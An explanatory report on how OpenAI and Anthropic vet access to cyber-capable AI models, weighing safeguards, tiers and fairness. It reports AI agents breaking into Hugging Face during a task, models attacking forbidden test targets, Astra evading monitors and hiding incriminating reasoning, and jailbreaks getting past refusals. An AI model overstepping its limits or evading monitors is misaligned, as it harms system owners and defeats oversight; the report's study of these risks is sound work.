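# Vetting access to dual-use cyber capabilities in AI, and who controls it

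## What is being restricted, and the case for restricting it

A dual-use cyber capability is one that helps both defenders and attackers, such as finding software flaws or working out how to exploit them. The strongest AI models have such capabilities, and since early 2026 the companies that make them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have allowed full use of these capabilities only to people and organisations they have vetted. The company checks who an applicant is, what work they do and how they secure their accounts before it loosens a model's restrictions. Everyone else gets a model that declines much of the same work. The idea, which a 2025 report called "differential access", predates these programmes and is meant to let defenders get ahead of attackers. The dispute is mostly over who should decide which applicants count as defenders, and how.

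### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to break in, like a door bolt so short that a plastic card pushed into the gap will open the door. An exploit is the means of using that flaw, like the card and the knowledge of where to push it. A patch fixes the flaw, as a longer bolt would. The same software can run on millions of computers, so whoever finds a flaw in it can break into all of them, except those where the patch has been installed.

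OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 skipped a safety check when it converted values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could come out as an unexpectedly large number. If a web page used that number as a position in a list, V8 could wrongly assume the position was inside the list, and an attacker could read or overwrite memory outside it. OpenAI's researchers found the flaw with one of the company's models and reported it privately to Google, which fixed it. A criminal with the same model could have found the flaw and exploited it instead of reporting it.

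The request "find vulnerabilities in my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), is hard to handle because the defender and the attacker differ only in whether the code is theirs, which a model can't check. Anyone can download the Linux source code and paste it in, and a good answer would give both the same list of flaws. Allowing the search but forbidding the exploit doesn't help much, because a suspected flaw may turn out to be harmless and the surest way to find out is to try to exploit it. Researchers also test a server's defences by breaking in to see what an attacker could do, as *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) explains.

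### What the models can now do

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security research, to a small group of approved customers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI used the model to reproduce 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux and develop working exploits for 948 of them. With the same harness (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions), GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model in July, had produced 166. The run that produced the 948 exploits cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, and generated a patch for each, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*.

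These exploits all turn an ordinary account on a machine into full administrator control, so an attacker must already have access to that machine. Shao reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that about a third were already under public discussion, so an attacker could have started on those without discovering anything. The wider family of models can also develop remote attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security laboratory Irregular, describes an exploit that Astra developed against a widely used database system. Anyone able to reach the server over a network could use it.

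OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, which sets risk thresholds for the company's own models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without a human directing the individual steps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated network that the UK government's AI Security Institute built with strong security controls and no planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol never did. However, Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, notes that neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

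Astra, which OpenAI released broadly in September, also carries the Critical rating, so the public already has a model roughly as capable as GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, while Riley adds that Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long multistep work. OpenAI is therefore mostly restricting access to a model that refuses fewer requests, rather than to much greater capability.

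### The layers of a restricted release

No company claims to know users' intentions. OpenAI says it aims to make prohibited attacks harder, less certain and easier to detect without needlessly limiting defensive work, and it combines several imperfect measures to do this.

The first safeguard is training the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords. Refusals depend only on the text of the conversation, so they work when it reveals the user's purpose, but a user can easily lie about owning the target server. People also write prompts, known as jailbreaks, to get around the training. On a set of cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI assembled, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and Astra refused 91.5%, so about one in twelve still got past Astra.

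Classifiers are automated filters that monitor requests for signs of suspicious activity and can block them. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and that they can create friction for harmless users. Because the blocked activity is only potentially harmful, the increase could come from blocking more attackers, more defenders, or some mixture. Classifiers have one advantage over refusals, which is that a company can build them to compare several conversations and catch an attacker who splits a job into innocent-looking pieces. They still cannot determine whether the target's owner gave permission.

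Identity checks give a company evidence from outside the conversation. Applicants prove who they are and sign a statement that their work is authorised. The company then knows whom to hold responsible, which deters people with a career to lose. It still does not know what someone with a clean record intends to do next month, or whether the person typing is the one it approved. The second gap explains why OpenAI has required individuals in its vetted programme to log in with a physical security key since September 2026, and why by default it accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks.

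An access tier is a level of permission with its own models, safeguards and entry requirements. OpenAI, for instance, separates defensive work such as code review from penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A tier matches the tool to the declared job, which limits what a person wrongly admitted to a lower tier can get. But it can't distinguish an honest penetration tester from a dishonest one, because both declare the same job.

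The companies also train separate, more permissive models because a standard model can keep refusing requests even when its outer filters are removed for vetted users. In August, OpenAI tested this with requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the filters in place and 2.0% with the filters removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. A permissive model has no information about a user's intent, and by design it leaves that judgement to the checks made before access is granted and the monitoring that follows.

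That monitoring depends on data retention, which means the company stores prompts and outputs so that it can look for misuse. Weeks of activity are better evidence than any single request. For example, if a tester with a contract from a bank sends prompts about a hospital, the company has reason to ask why. But the company cannot see what users do with an exploit on their own machines, and although it can close an account, it cannot take the exploit back. Retention also creates a risk for honest users, because their stored prompts may describe unpatched vulnerabilities in their own systems.

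### The argument for vetting

The case for restricting access needs four premises:

1. A model with these abilities and no restrictions would do serious harm in the wrong hands.
2. Defenders need time to repair what such models can find.
3. A company can sort applicants well enough that those it admits are overwhelmingly defenders.
4. The restriction lasts long enough for the repairs to happen before attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere.

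If all four hold, a vetted release is better than releasing the unrestricted model to everyone, which gives up the head start, or withholding it entirely, which gives up the repairs.

The best evidence for the first premise concerns unskilled users. Anthropic reports that engineers with no formal security training asked its Claude Mythos Preview model to find a way of running code on someone else's machine, went to bed, and woke to a complete working exploit. Expert attackers could already do such work, but the worry is how many other people now can. Experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) hold that established security practices and policy can largely control the risk. This view weakens predictions of catastrophe more than it weakens the case for vetting, because those practices include installing patches, which takes time. A model may also overstep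 on its own. Riley recounts that in July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task. In a later test full of easy but forbidden targets, GPT-5.6-Cyber went outside its permitted limits in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. Vetting customers does not prevent this, but it limits how many people run a model with loosened safeguards.

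A broken embargo in May 2026 illustrates the second premise. People who find a serious flaw usually agree to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret while the software's maintainers prepare a patch. After this embargo had broken, *Dirty Frag* (Kim, 2026) disclosed a flaw that gave administrator control on all major versions of Linux, when no patch existed. Every affected machine was exposed until somebody wrote a patch and the machine's owner installed it. More than 100 companies have since signed a letter warning of a narrow "defenders' window" before AI-powered attacks grow more sophisticated (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). The letter is weaker evidence than the broken embargo because its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell the tools they recommend.

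The third premise is the hardest to establish. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 100 of them are attackers, and the check catches 90% of attackers but wrongly rejects 10% of honest applicants. It stops 90 attackers, lets in 10, and turns away 9,990 defenders, or 111 for each attacker stopped. That may be justified if one attacker can do enormous damage, but not if the attacker can simply use another model. What counts as *well enough* therefore depends on the other premises. One way to rely less on vetting is to control where the tool runs as well as who holds it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes confining offensive AI to audited practice networks and passing on what it learns through agents that can only defend.

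On the fourth point, the lead that restriction gives defenders is probably short. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on hacking-contest problems rose from 27% to 76% between two of the company's models released three months apart. In February 2026, OpenAI predicted that many capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so their makers cannot vet users. By August, researchers were also worried about cheaper models, according to Johnson's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026). The argument for restriction still holds if the lead is short, since even a few months are valuable if defenders use them. But admitting defenders slowly, or admitting only a few, reduces the head start that the restriction is meant to give them.

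### Three objections as testable claims

Critics say vetting concentrates control in a few hands. The number of vetting programmes can't settle whether they are right, because three companies with the same criteria amount to one gatekeeper. Their claim would be stronger if applicants rejected by one company could not find a comparable model elsewhere, if a company or government could withdraw access without giving reasons or hearing an appeal, or if security firms had built products that would stop working when access was withdrawn. It would be weaker if companies used independent criteria and reached different decisions, if there were a working appeals process, or if an open-weight model of similar strength were available.

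The claim that commercial interest shapes who is trusted starts from an openly acknowledged motive. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before, and reports that OpenAI sees this market as an important way to increase its sales to businesses. Showing that access decisions are biased would require evidence beyond the motive, such as customers, investors or partners being admitted ahead of applicants with an equal or greater security need, or rivals being kept waiting. Admitting competitors, or turning away a large customer on security grounds, would be evidence against bias, as would giving free access to people who will never pay. The $10 million in usage credits that OpenAI offered defenders in February is ambiguous evidence, since credits also attract users to a product.

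The remaining claim is that opaque or costly vetting shuts out small defenders, independent researchers (people who look for vulnerabilities without an employer's backing) and students. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. This shows that the safeguards get in the way of honest work, a problem vetting should relieve, but not which defenders get that relief. Lower approval rates for individuals than for large firms doing the same work would support the claim, as would entry requirements that only a company can meet, long waits, or rejections without reasons. Similar approval rates and prompt, explained decisions would undercut it. OpenAI's programme accepts individuals as well as organisations, but judging whether it shuts out students also requires knowing how many of them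 get in.

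## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

### From the pilot to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI launched its vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a pilot on February 5, 2026. Individuals could join by passing an automated identity check. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, describes the check as a photo of a government-issued ID, which the verification company Persona processes. Members then got fewer refusals when doing security work. Researchers and teams who wanted a still more permissive model could only express interest and wait for an invitation. The programme has kept this structure, with automated entry to the lower tier and selection by OpenAI for the higher one.

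The pilot came with $10 million in credits for OpenAI's models. Applicants needed a record of finding and fixing flaws in critical infrastructure or open-source software. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first recipients as Socket and Semgrep, which work on the security of third-party software components, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which do vulnerability research. OpenAI introduced the grants by noting that many organisations have no round-the-clock team to respond when news of a flaw breaks on a Friday night. All four recipients are security specialists, so such organisations benefit indirectly, although a fix to a popular open-source library does reach everyone who uses it. By late June, OpenAI was also naming all four as partners in other projects. The grants are therefore weak evidence of commercial interest, because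 the firms that were useful partners were also the skilled researchers.

On April 14, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It also added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The top tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code, which is how analysts usually have to examine malware. OpenAI first offered the model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets to use them. Two days later, OpenAI named 17 participating organisations. Eight were banks or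 asset managers, and the rest were technology and security companies, including Cisco and Nvidia. Companies naturally publicise their best-known members, so the list isn't good evidence about the thousands of individuals.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on May 7 as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the three levels of access using a published flaw in a popular tool for building websites. The user first asks for a working exploit to confirm that a patch works. Ordinary GPT-5.5 blocks the request or offers harmless substitutes, such as a scanner that looks for outdated versions. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user then asks for the exploit to be run against a live test machine, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines,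 while GPT-5.5-Cyber breaks into the machine and retrieves details of its operating system.

The May preview was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. The full version, released on June 22, gave people in the highest tier a model that was both more permissive and more capable. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), GPT-5.5-Cyber turned known flaws into working exploits in 39.5% of the tasks on ExploitGym, a standard test, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. In the same announcement, OpenAI says that advanced defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few".

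In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removed the outer filters from general-purpose models for defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red added models trained specially for security, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber, for penetration testing and exploit development. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who called this a good first step. He said Blue closed a gap left by safeguards that had stopped Hugging Face's own staff from using the leading models while they dealt with the July break-in.

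GPT-6 Astra complicated the scheme in September because OpenAI judged that loosening the model's restrictions for everyone in Blue would be too dangerous. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and that paying customers were due to get it within days. GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5, and Shao reports that OpenAI planned to extend it from the first approved customers to all of Red over the following weeks.

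### What OpenAI promised in April

The April announcement is the fullest statement of how OpenAI thought it should choose who gets access. OpenAI promised to use "clear, objective criteria", such as the identity checks that banks run on new customers, and said it would automate the process over time to avoid arbitrary decisions. It added that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

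Automated identity checks address part of the worry about gatekeepers. A program that compares a face with a passport doesn't take into account whether the applicant works for a large customer or a rival, and it can process thousands of people without anyone having to vouch for them. But the check doesn't reveal intent, so it is suitable where wrongly admitting someone does limited damage, and less suitable as the damage grows.

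OpenAI allowed for a strict upper tier in the same text. It judged its existing safeguards good enough for broad release of current models, but said models deliberately made more permissive for security work needed more restrictive deployment. It also warned that it might limit their use where it couldn't see how they were being used, for example when a customer's prompts left no stored record or reached the model through another company's platform. The strict tier therefore doesn't in itself break a promise. The more important questions are how much of the useful work OpenAI has placed in that tier and whether the checks below it have stayed objective.

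### The rules in force in November 2026

OpenAI's help page for the programme, as it stood in the second half of November, sets out the safeguards model by model.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
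| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | All Red organisations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

The second row matters most for Blue. In August, Blue loosened the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading general model. By late November it had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not Astra or any model numbered 6.1 or 6.2. Blue members can use Astra and the 6.1 and 6.2 models only under the same safeguards as unvetted customers.

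OpenAI has said it intends to close this gap. On September 1 it wrote that a small group of testers would be the first to use Astra for advanced security work, and that access through Blue would expand afterwards. Shao reports that in early November the company was widening the tests to more organisations and individual researchers. About two weeks later, Blue as a whole still had Astra with standard safeguards, and OpenAI said on its help page only that it was working on this. Meanwhile, OpenAI had added Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the list of models whose safeguards it loosens only for Red.

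Under the November rules, individuals also cannot apply for Red, although some have access as an exception. In August, OpenAI had described both Blue and Red as available to "approved individuals and organizations". A person outside an approved business can therefore apply only for Blue, however good their record. A company that already has Red must now get a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

After OpenAI approves an organisation, an administrator there still has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects, and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, switch it on when they need it. Ordinary work therefore stays under the usual safeguards. Because each approved organisation chooses which of its staff get access, some of the vetting happens outside OpenAI.

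### What an individual needs

An individual applying for Blue must meet four requirements:

- be at least 18 years old;
- have an eligible paid plan;
- turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security and register at least one physical security key, a small device that proves its owner is the person logging in;
- pass an identity check.

The application process checks the applicant's plan and account security before the identity check can start. Advanced Account Security turns off passwords, codes sent by text message and ordinary email recovery. This protects vetted accounts from theft, but someone who loses every sign-in method and the recovery keys may also lose the account. In May, OpenAI required individuals with access to the most permissive models to turn on the new security settings, but gave organisations the easier option of attesting that their own login systems resist phishing (attempts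 to trick people into handing over their login details).

These requirements are all objective in the sense OpenAI meant in April. An applicant can check them in advance, and two reviewers looking at the same account and passport should agree. But meeting them does not guarantee approval. OpenAI says it also considers risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a 19-year-old student has that ability. OpenAI could reduce such disagreement by publishing what counts, such as a number of confirmed vulnerability reports or responsibility for software that many other projects use. The condition it had already set for its $10 million in credits, a proven record of finding and fixing flaws, is easier for an outsider to check.

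The criterion makes sense if OpenAI can safely admit only so many people, because it favors those whose work protects the most others. The maintainer of an encryption library protects far more people than a hobbyist with a home server. But OpenAI is then judging how useful applicants are, not whether they are attackers, and the hobbyist is also a legitimate defender. If OpenAI turns the hobbyist down for not helping the wider ecosystem enough, it has decided who gets to defend themselves, which it said in April it shouldn't do.

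The criterion may also matter for the commercial claim. A security vendor with thousands of customers can show a wide effect more easily than a lone researcher, and is also likely to spend more on AI models. OpenAI says that no contract or purchase guarantees access, but the criterion could still favour large customers. Testing this would require comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants with similar skills.

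Rejected applicants can't supply much of that comparison. In August, OpenAI's troubleshooting page said that verification allowed no retries or appeals, and that support staff could neither overrule a result nor explain it in detail. A detailed explanation would help an attacker prepare a better application, which is a security reason for saying little. But that doesn't explain why an honest applicant couldn't ask a second person to review the decision.

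The automated process has also gone wrong at least once. According to the same page, OpenAI fixed a technical fault in its verification and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It accepted the blame, apologised and invited those users to reapply under the current requirements, but didn't promise to restore their access.

In September, OpenAI announced that it would approve every verified government entity for Blue, at half the standard price, and let these entities request Red. A town council, for example, only has to verify its status to get Blue. OpenAI could defend this policy by arguing that public bodies run essential services and are easy to hold to account. But the policy shows that the company is willing to guarantee Blue to a whole class of applicants, which it has not done for individuals who pass every check.

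### Why the top tier is stricter

OpenAI's main reason is the capability of its newest models. Its framework requires a model with Astra's Critical rating to have safeguards that reliably stop attackers from using it to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Loosening refusals removes part of that protection. Before the launch, OpenAI admitted that Astra's safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately wanted, including for defenders, and described this as a result of being cautious while it adjusted them. The strongest argument for keeping Astra out of Blue at first is that if OpenAI wrongly admits an attacker, the harm depends heavily on which model that attacker can use.

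The other danger OpenAI names is that a model might attack something on its own initiative, even when the user is honest. The company tested for this in a simulation with tempting targets that the model was not supposed to touch, and ran it without the usual cyber safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Judged by this behaviour alone, Sol is the riskier model, yet OpenAI lets Blue members use it with reduced refusals and does not let them use Astra that way.

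A rare lapse by a stronger model could still do more damage, and Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. It also reports that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to sabotage a task. These findings matter most in a permissive tier, which relies heavily on monitoring. Although the tests were deliberately hostile and OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall, the results are a good reason to begin with a small group and would support keeping the restriction until monitoring improves.

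Neither reason fully explains why Red is closed to individual applicants. Every Red organisation can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI rated High, one level below Critical. The model is dangerous mainly because it seldom refuses, so safety depends on the controls around it, which organisations are better able to provide. They can give access to named employees, confine the model to approved networks and run it on isolated machines. Goller similarly argues in Infosecurity Magazine that enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model", although Illumio sells products for dividing up networks and so has an interest in making that argument.

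Organisations tend to have these advantages, but an individual may have them too. A consultant working alone can rent an isolated test environment, use a fixed network address and show a client's written permission. A small company may do none of this well. If OpenAI is concerned about controls, it could require them and let anyone who has them apply. The present rule takes less work to run, and is perhaps safer while OpenAI learns how people use these models, but it means OpenAI turns some people away without checking whether they meet the standard.

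### Does the programme spread access or concentrate it?

The programme has clearly grown. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, compared with an April target of hundreds of teams. By June, the company had agreed partnerships with six national governments and with EU institutions. OpenAI could hardly have reached this scale by choosing each user personally. However, the September figure combines Blue and Red, and without the number of people rejected, we can't tell how hard it is to get in.

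OpenAI has also increased its funding for smaller defenders. In September it committed $1 billion in subsidised access, a hundred times the February credits, mostly to be used within six months. Priority goes to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and the maintainers of open-source software. This is better evidence of an effort to reach small defenders than the first four grants were, but a commitment doesn't show who received help. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* also states that neither funding nor model access is guaranteed to applicants.

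For many of these people, the lower levels may be enough. Anyone with an ordinary account can ask for a code review or a patch, and Blue adds malware analysis and help during a break-in. A local water company is more likely to need those things than a new exploit for a web browser. If most defensive work is of this kind, broad access to the lower levels spreads the benefits more than restricting the upper tier concentrates them.

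The arrangement is less favourable for people whose job is to find new flaws. Two equally skilled researchers might each suspect a weakness in a database. One works for a company with Red, where the administrator can grant access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed nearly all the advanced requests in OpenAI's August test. The other works alone and has Blue, where GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none. The test contained only advanced requests, so it exaggerates the difference in everyday work, and the May example shows that vetted users below the top level could already get a working exploit for a published flaw. But Blue access made almost no difference for the harder steps of proving that a new flaw is dangerous.

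Restrictions at the top might matter less if the permissive models moved down to Blue as newer ones arrived. General-purpose models have done so, most recently GPT-6 Sol, but the specialised ones have not. GPT-5.5-Cyber was released in May, and OpenAI plans to remove it from its API on February 1, 2027. Blue members have never had access to it, even though two newer and stronger cyber models are already available above Blue. In May, OpenAI expected access to broaden as its checks improved. Access to Red has since expanded from defenders of critical infrastructure to every approved organisation, but over the same months OpenAI closed Red to new individual applicants and kept its newest flagship models out of Blue's reduced safeguards. The programme has more members than it did in April, but people who join as individuals are now further from its top level of access.

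## Project Glasswing: Anthropic chooses the first defenders

OpenAI lets anyone apply for the lower level of its programme, but Anthropic chose the first organisations itself. On April 7, 2026, it announced the model Claude Mythos Preview, said it did not plan to release it to the public, and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing. They were to find and fix flaws in their own software and in shared open-source software before attackers had a similar model.

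Anthropic says in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that in a few weeks of using the model it found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone who could connect to a machine running it crash that machine. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level of capability soon and feared that some would be less careful.

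Anthropic's approach differed from OpenAI's largely because Anthropic had less confidence in its own safeguards. OpenAI trusted its refusals and classifiers enough to give the public a restricted version of its leading models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 22, 2026) says that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore had no restricted version to offer and could only decide who got access to the model.

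### Who got in, and on what grounds

Anthropic named eleven launch partners. Nine are technology or security companies: Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic described the other members only as more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members shared up to $100 million in usage credits. After using these, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

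The named partners would probably appear on anyone's list. The policy researchers Ee and Kraprayoon had recommended much the same group in the May 2025 report that coined "differential access". In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), they recall proposing small coalitions between AI developers and "keystone defenders", whose software many others depend on, with Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples. But they also point out that the first members were mostly large US firms, although much of the world's important digital infrastructure is elsewhere.

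On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members include suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, along with businesses and nonprofits whose code many others rely on. A successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access.

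This is a reasonable way to ration a dangerous tool, and it is more specific than OpenAI's interest in whether an applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It also favours large organisations by design. A regional hospital would not meet the criterion, however badly it needs help, because it cannot endanger 100 million people. The figure applies only to *most* members, so Anthropic must have admitted some on other grounds, which it did not explain.

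Neither announcement lists the 40 or the 150 organisations. Some, such as the internet company Cloudflare, are known because they or Anthropic mentioned their work. Anthropic also didn't say how many organisations it had turned down, how it estimated the harm from an attack, what its security requirements were, or who in the company made the final decision. Security is a plausible reason to keep the names private, since a list would show attackers whose accounts were worth stealing, but it doesn't apply to the number of refusals or the method of estimating harm.

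These gaps make it hard to tell whether commercial interest affected the choice. Three of the eleven named partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also offer the model to members through their cloud services, and every member could become a paying customer when the credits run out. But Anthropic also chose the Linux Foundation, which is a nonprofit, and Google builds competing models. As with OpenAI, outsiders can't settle the question because they don't know which organisations Anthropic rejected.

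### What the large companies found and fixed

After about six weeks, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false alarm rate lower than that of human testers.

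Anthropic doesn't say who assigned these severity ratings. It did publish a check of the model's ratings from a separate scan of open-source software. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real but found that only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. If the partners' total relies on the model's own ratings, it may be too high by a similar proportion.

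The evidence of repairs at large companies is good but incomplete. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Palo Alto Networks published a release with over five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. However, Anthropic selected these examples and did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had repaired in total. The company said it could not publish details until patches were widely installed, because the details would help attackers.

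### What happened in open-source software

The open-source figures are lower and easier to check. As of May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the affected projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026) shows that a slightly higher figure also in circulation, 97, counts patched flaws of every severity. Anthropic (2026) has since updated its public dashboard, most recently on November 2, and the later counts include flaws that its other models found.

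| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers patched more than 500 further flaws in a little over five months. Over the same period, the number of unpatched flaws that Anthropic had reported roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. In May, the company attributed the low number of patches partly to being early in the 90 days it normally gives maintainers before publishing a flaw. By November, those 90 days had passed for everything it had reported in May, although it made about two thirds of its reports later.

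*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". That number comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, whereas 629 is Anthropic's own count of patches released since it reported the flaws. Anthropic withholds most details of a finding until its disclosure period ends, which may account for part of the difference. The 629 is probably closer to the number of actual repairs, but outsiders can't check all of it yet.

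VulnCheck's complaint about duplicates is stronger. Between September and November, Anthropic marked more than 1,600 ledger entries as repeats of its own findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges the repeats and says the company stopped counting them, which made some of its totals fall. Anthropic also counts a finding as valid even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. The 94% of reviewed findings it describes as valid is therefore an upper limit on the share that were useful.

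VulnCheck also reports that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The same result would follow if the programme had worked, since private reporting is meant to get flaws patched before attackers use them.

### Whether access or repair was the limit

Anthropic says that finding flaws is no longer the hard part. In October it reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had more than 29,000 possible flaws, had reviewed about 6,000, and remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check them. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, are under similar pressure. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

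When companies own their code and employ people to fix it, a better model leads fairly directly to more repairs. In May, Anthropic released a tool called Claude Security to business customers. It used a model that was weaker than Mythos Preview and that anyone could buy. Within three weeks, customers had used the tool to patch over 2,100 flaws, many times the number of open-source repairs that had followed from Mythos Preview by then. Anthropic says this was because the customers were fixing their own software and did not need to go through volunteers. Being left out of Glasswing therefore probably did limit how much such companies could fix.

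Hospitals, ports and water companies mostly run software that others wrote, and they need to install patches without interrupting their services. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that many lack the staff to do this or to supervise a new AI tool. A model that finds flaws would do little for these organisations on its own. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, because the time it provides is wasted unless someone develops and distributes a vaccine. They want governments to pay for tools suited to such organisations and for engineers to install them.

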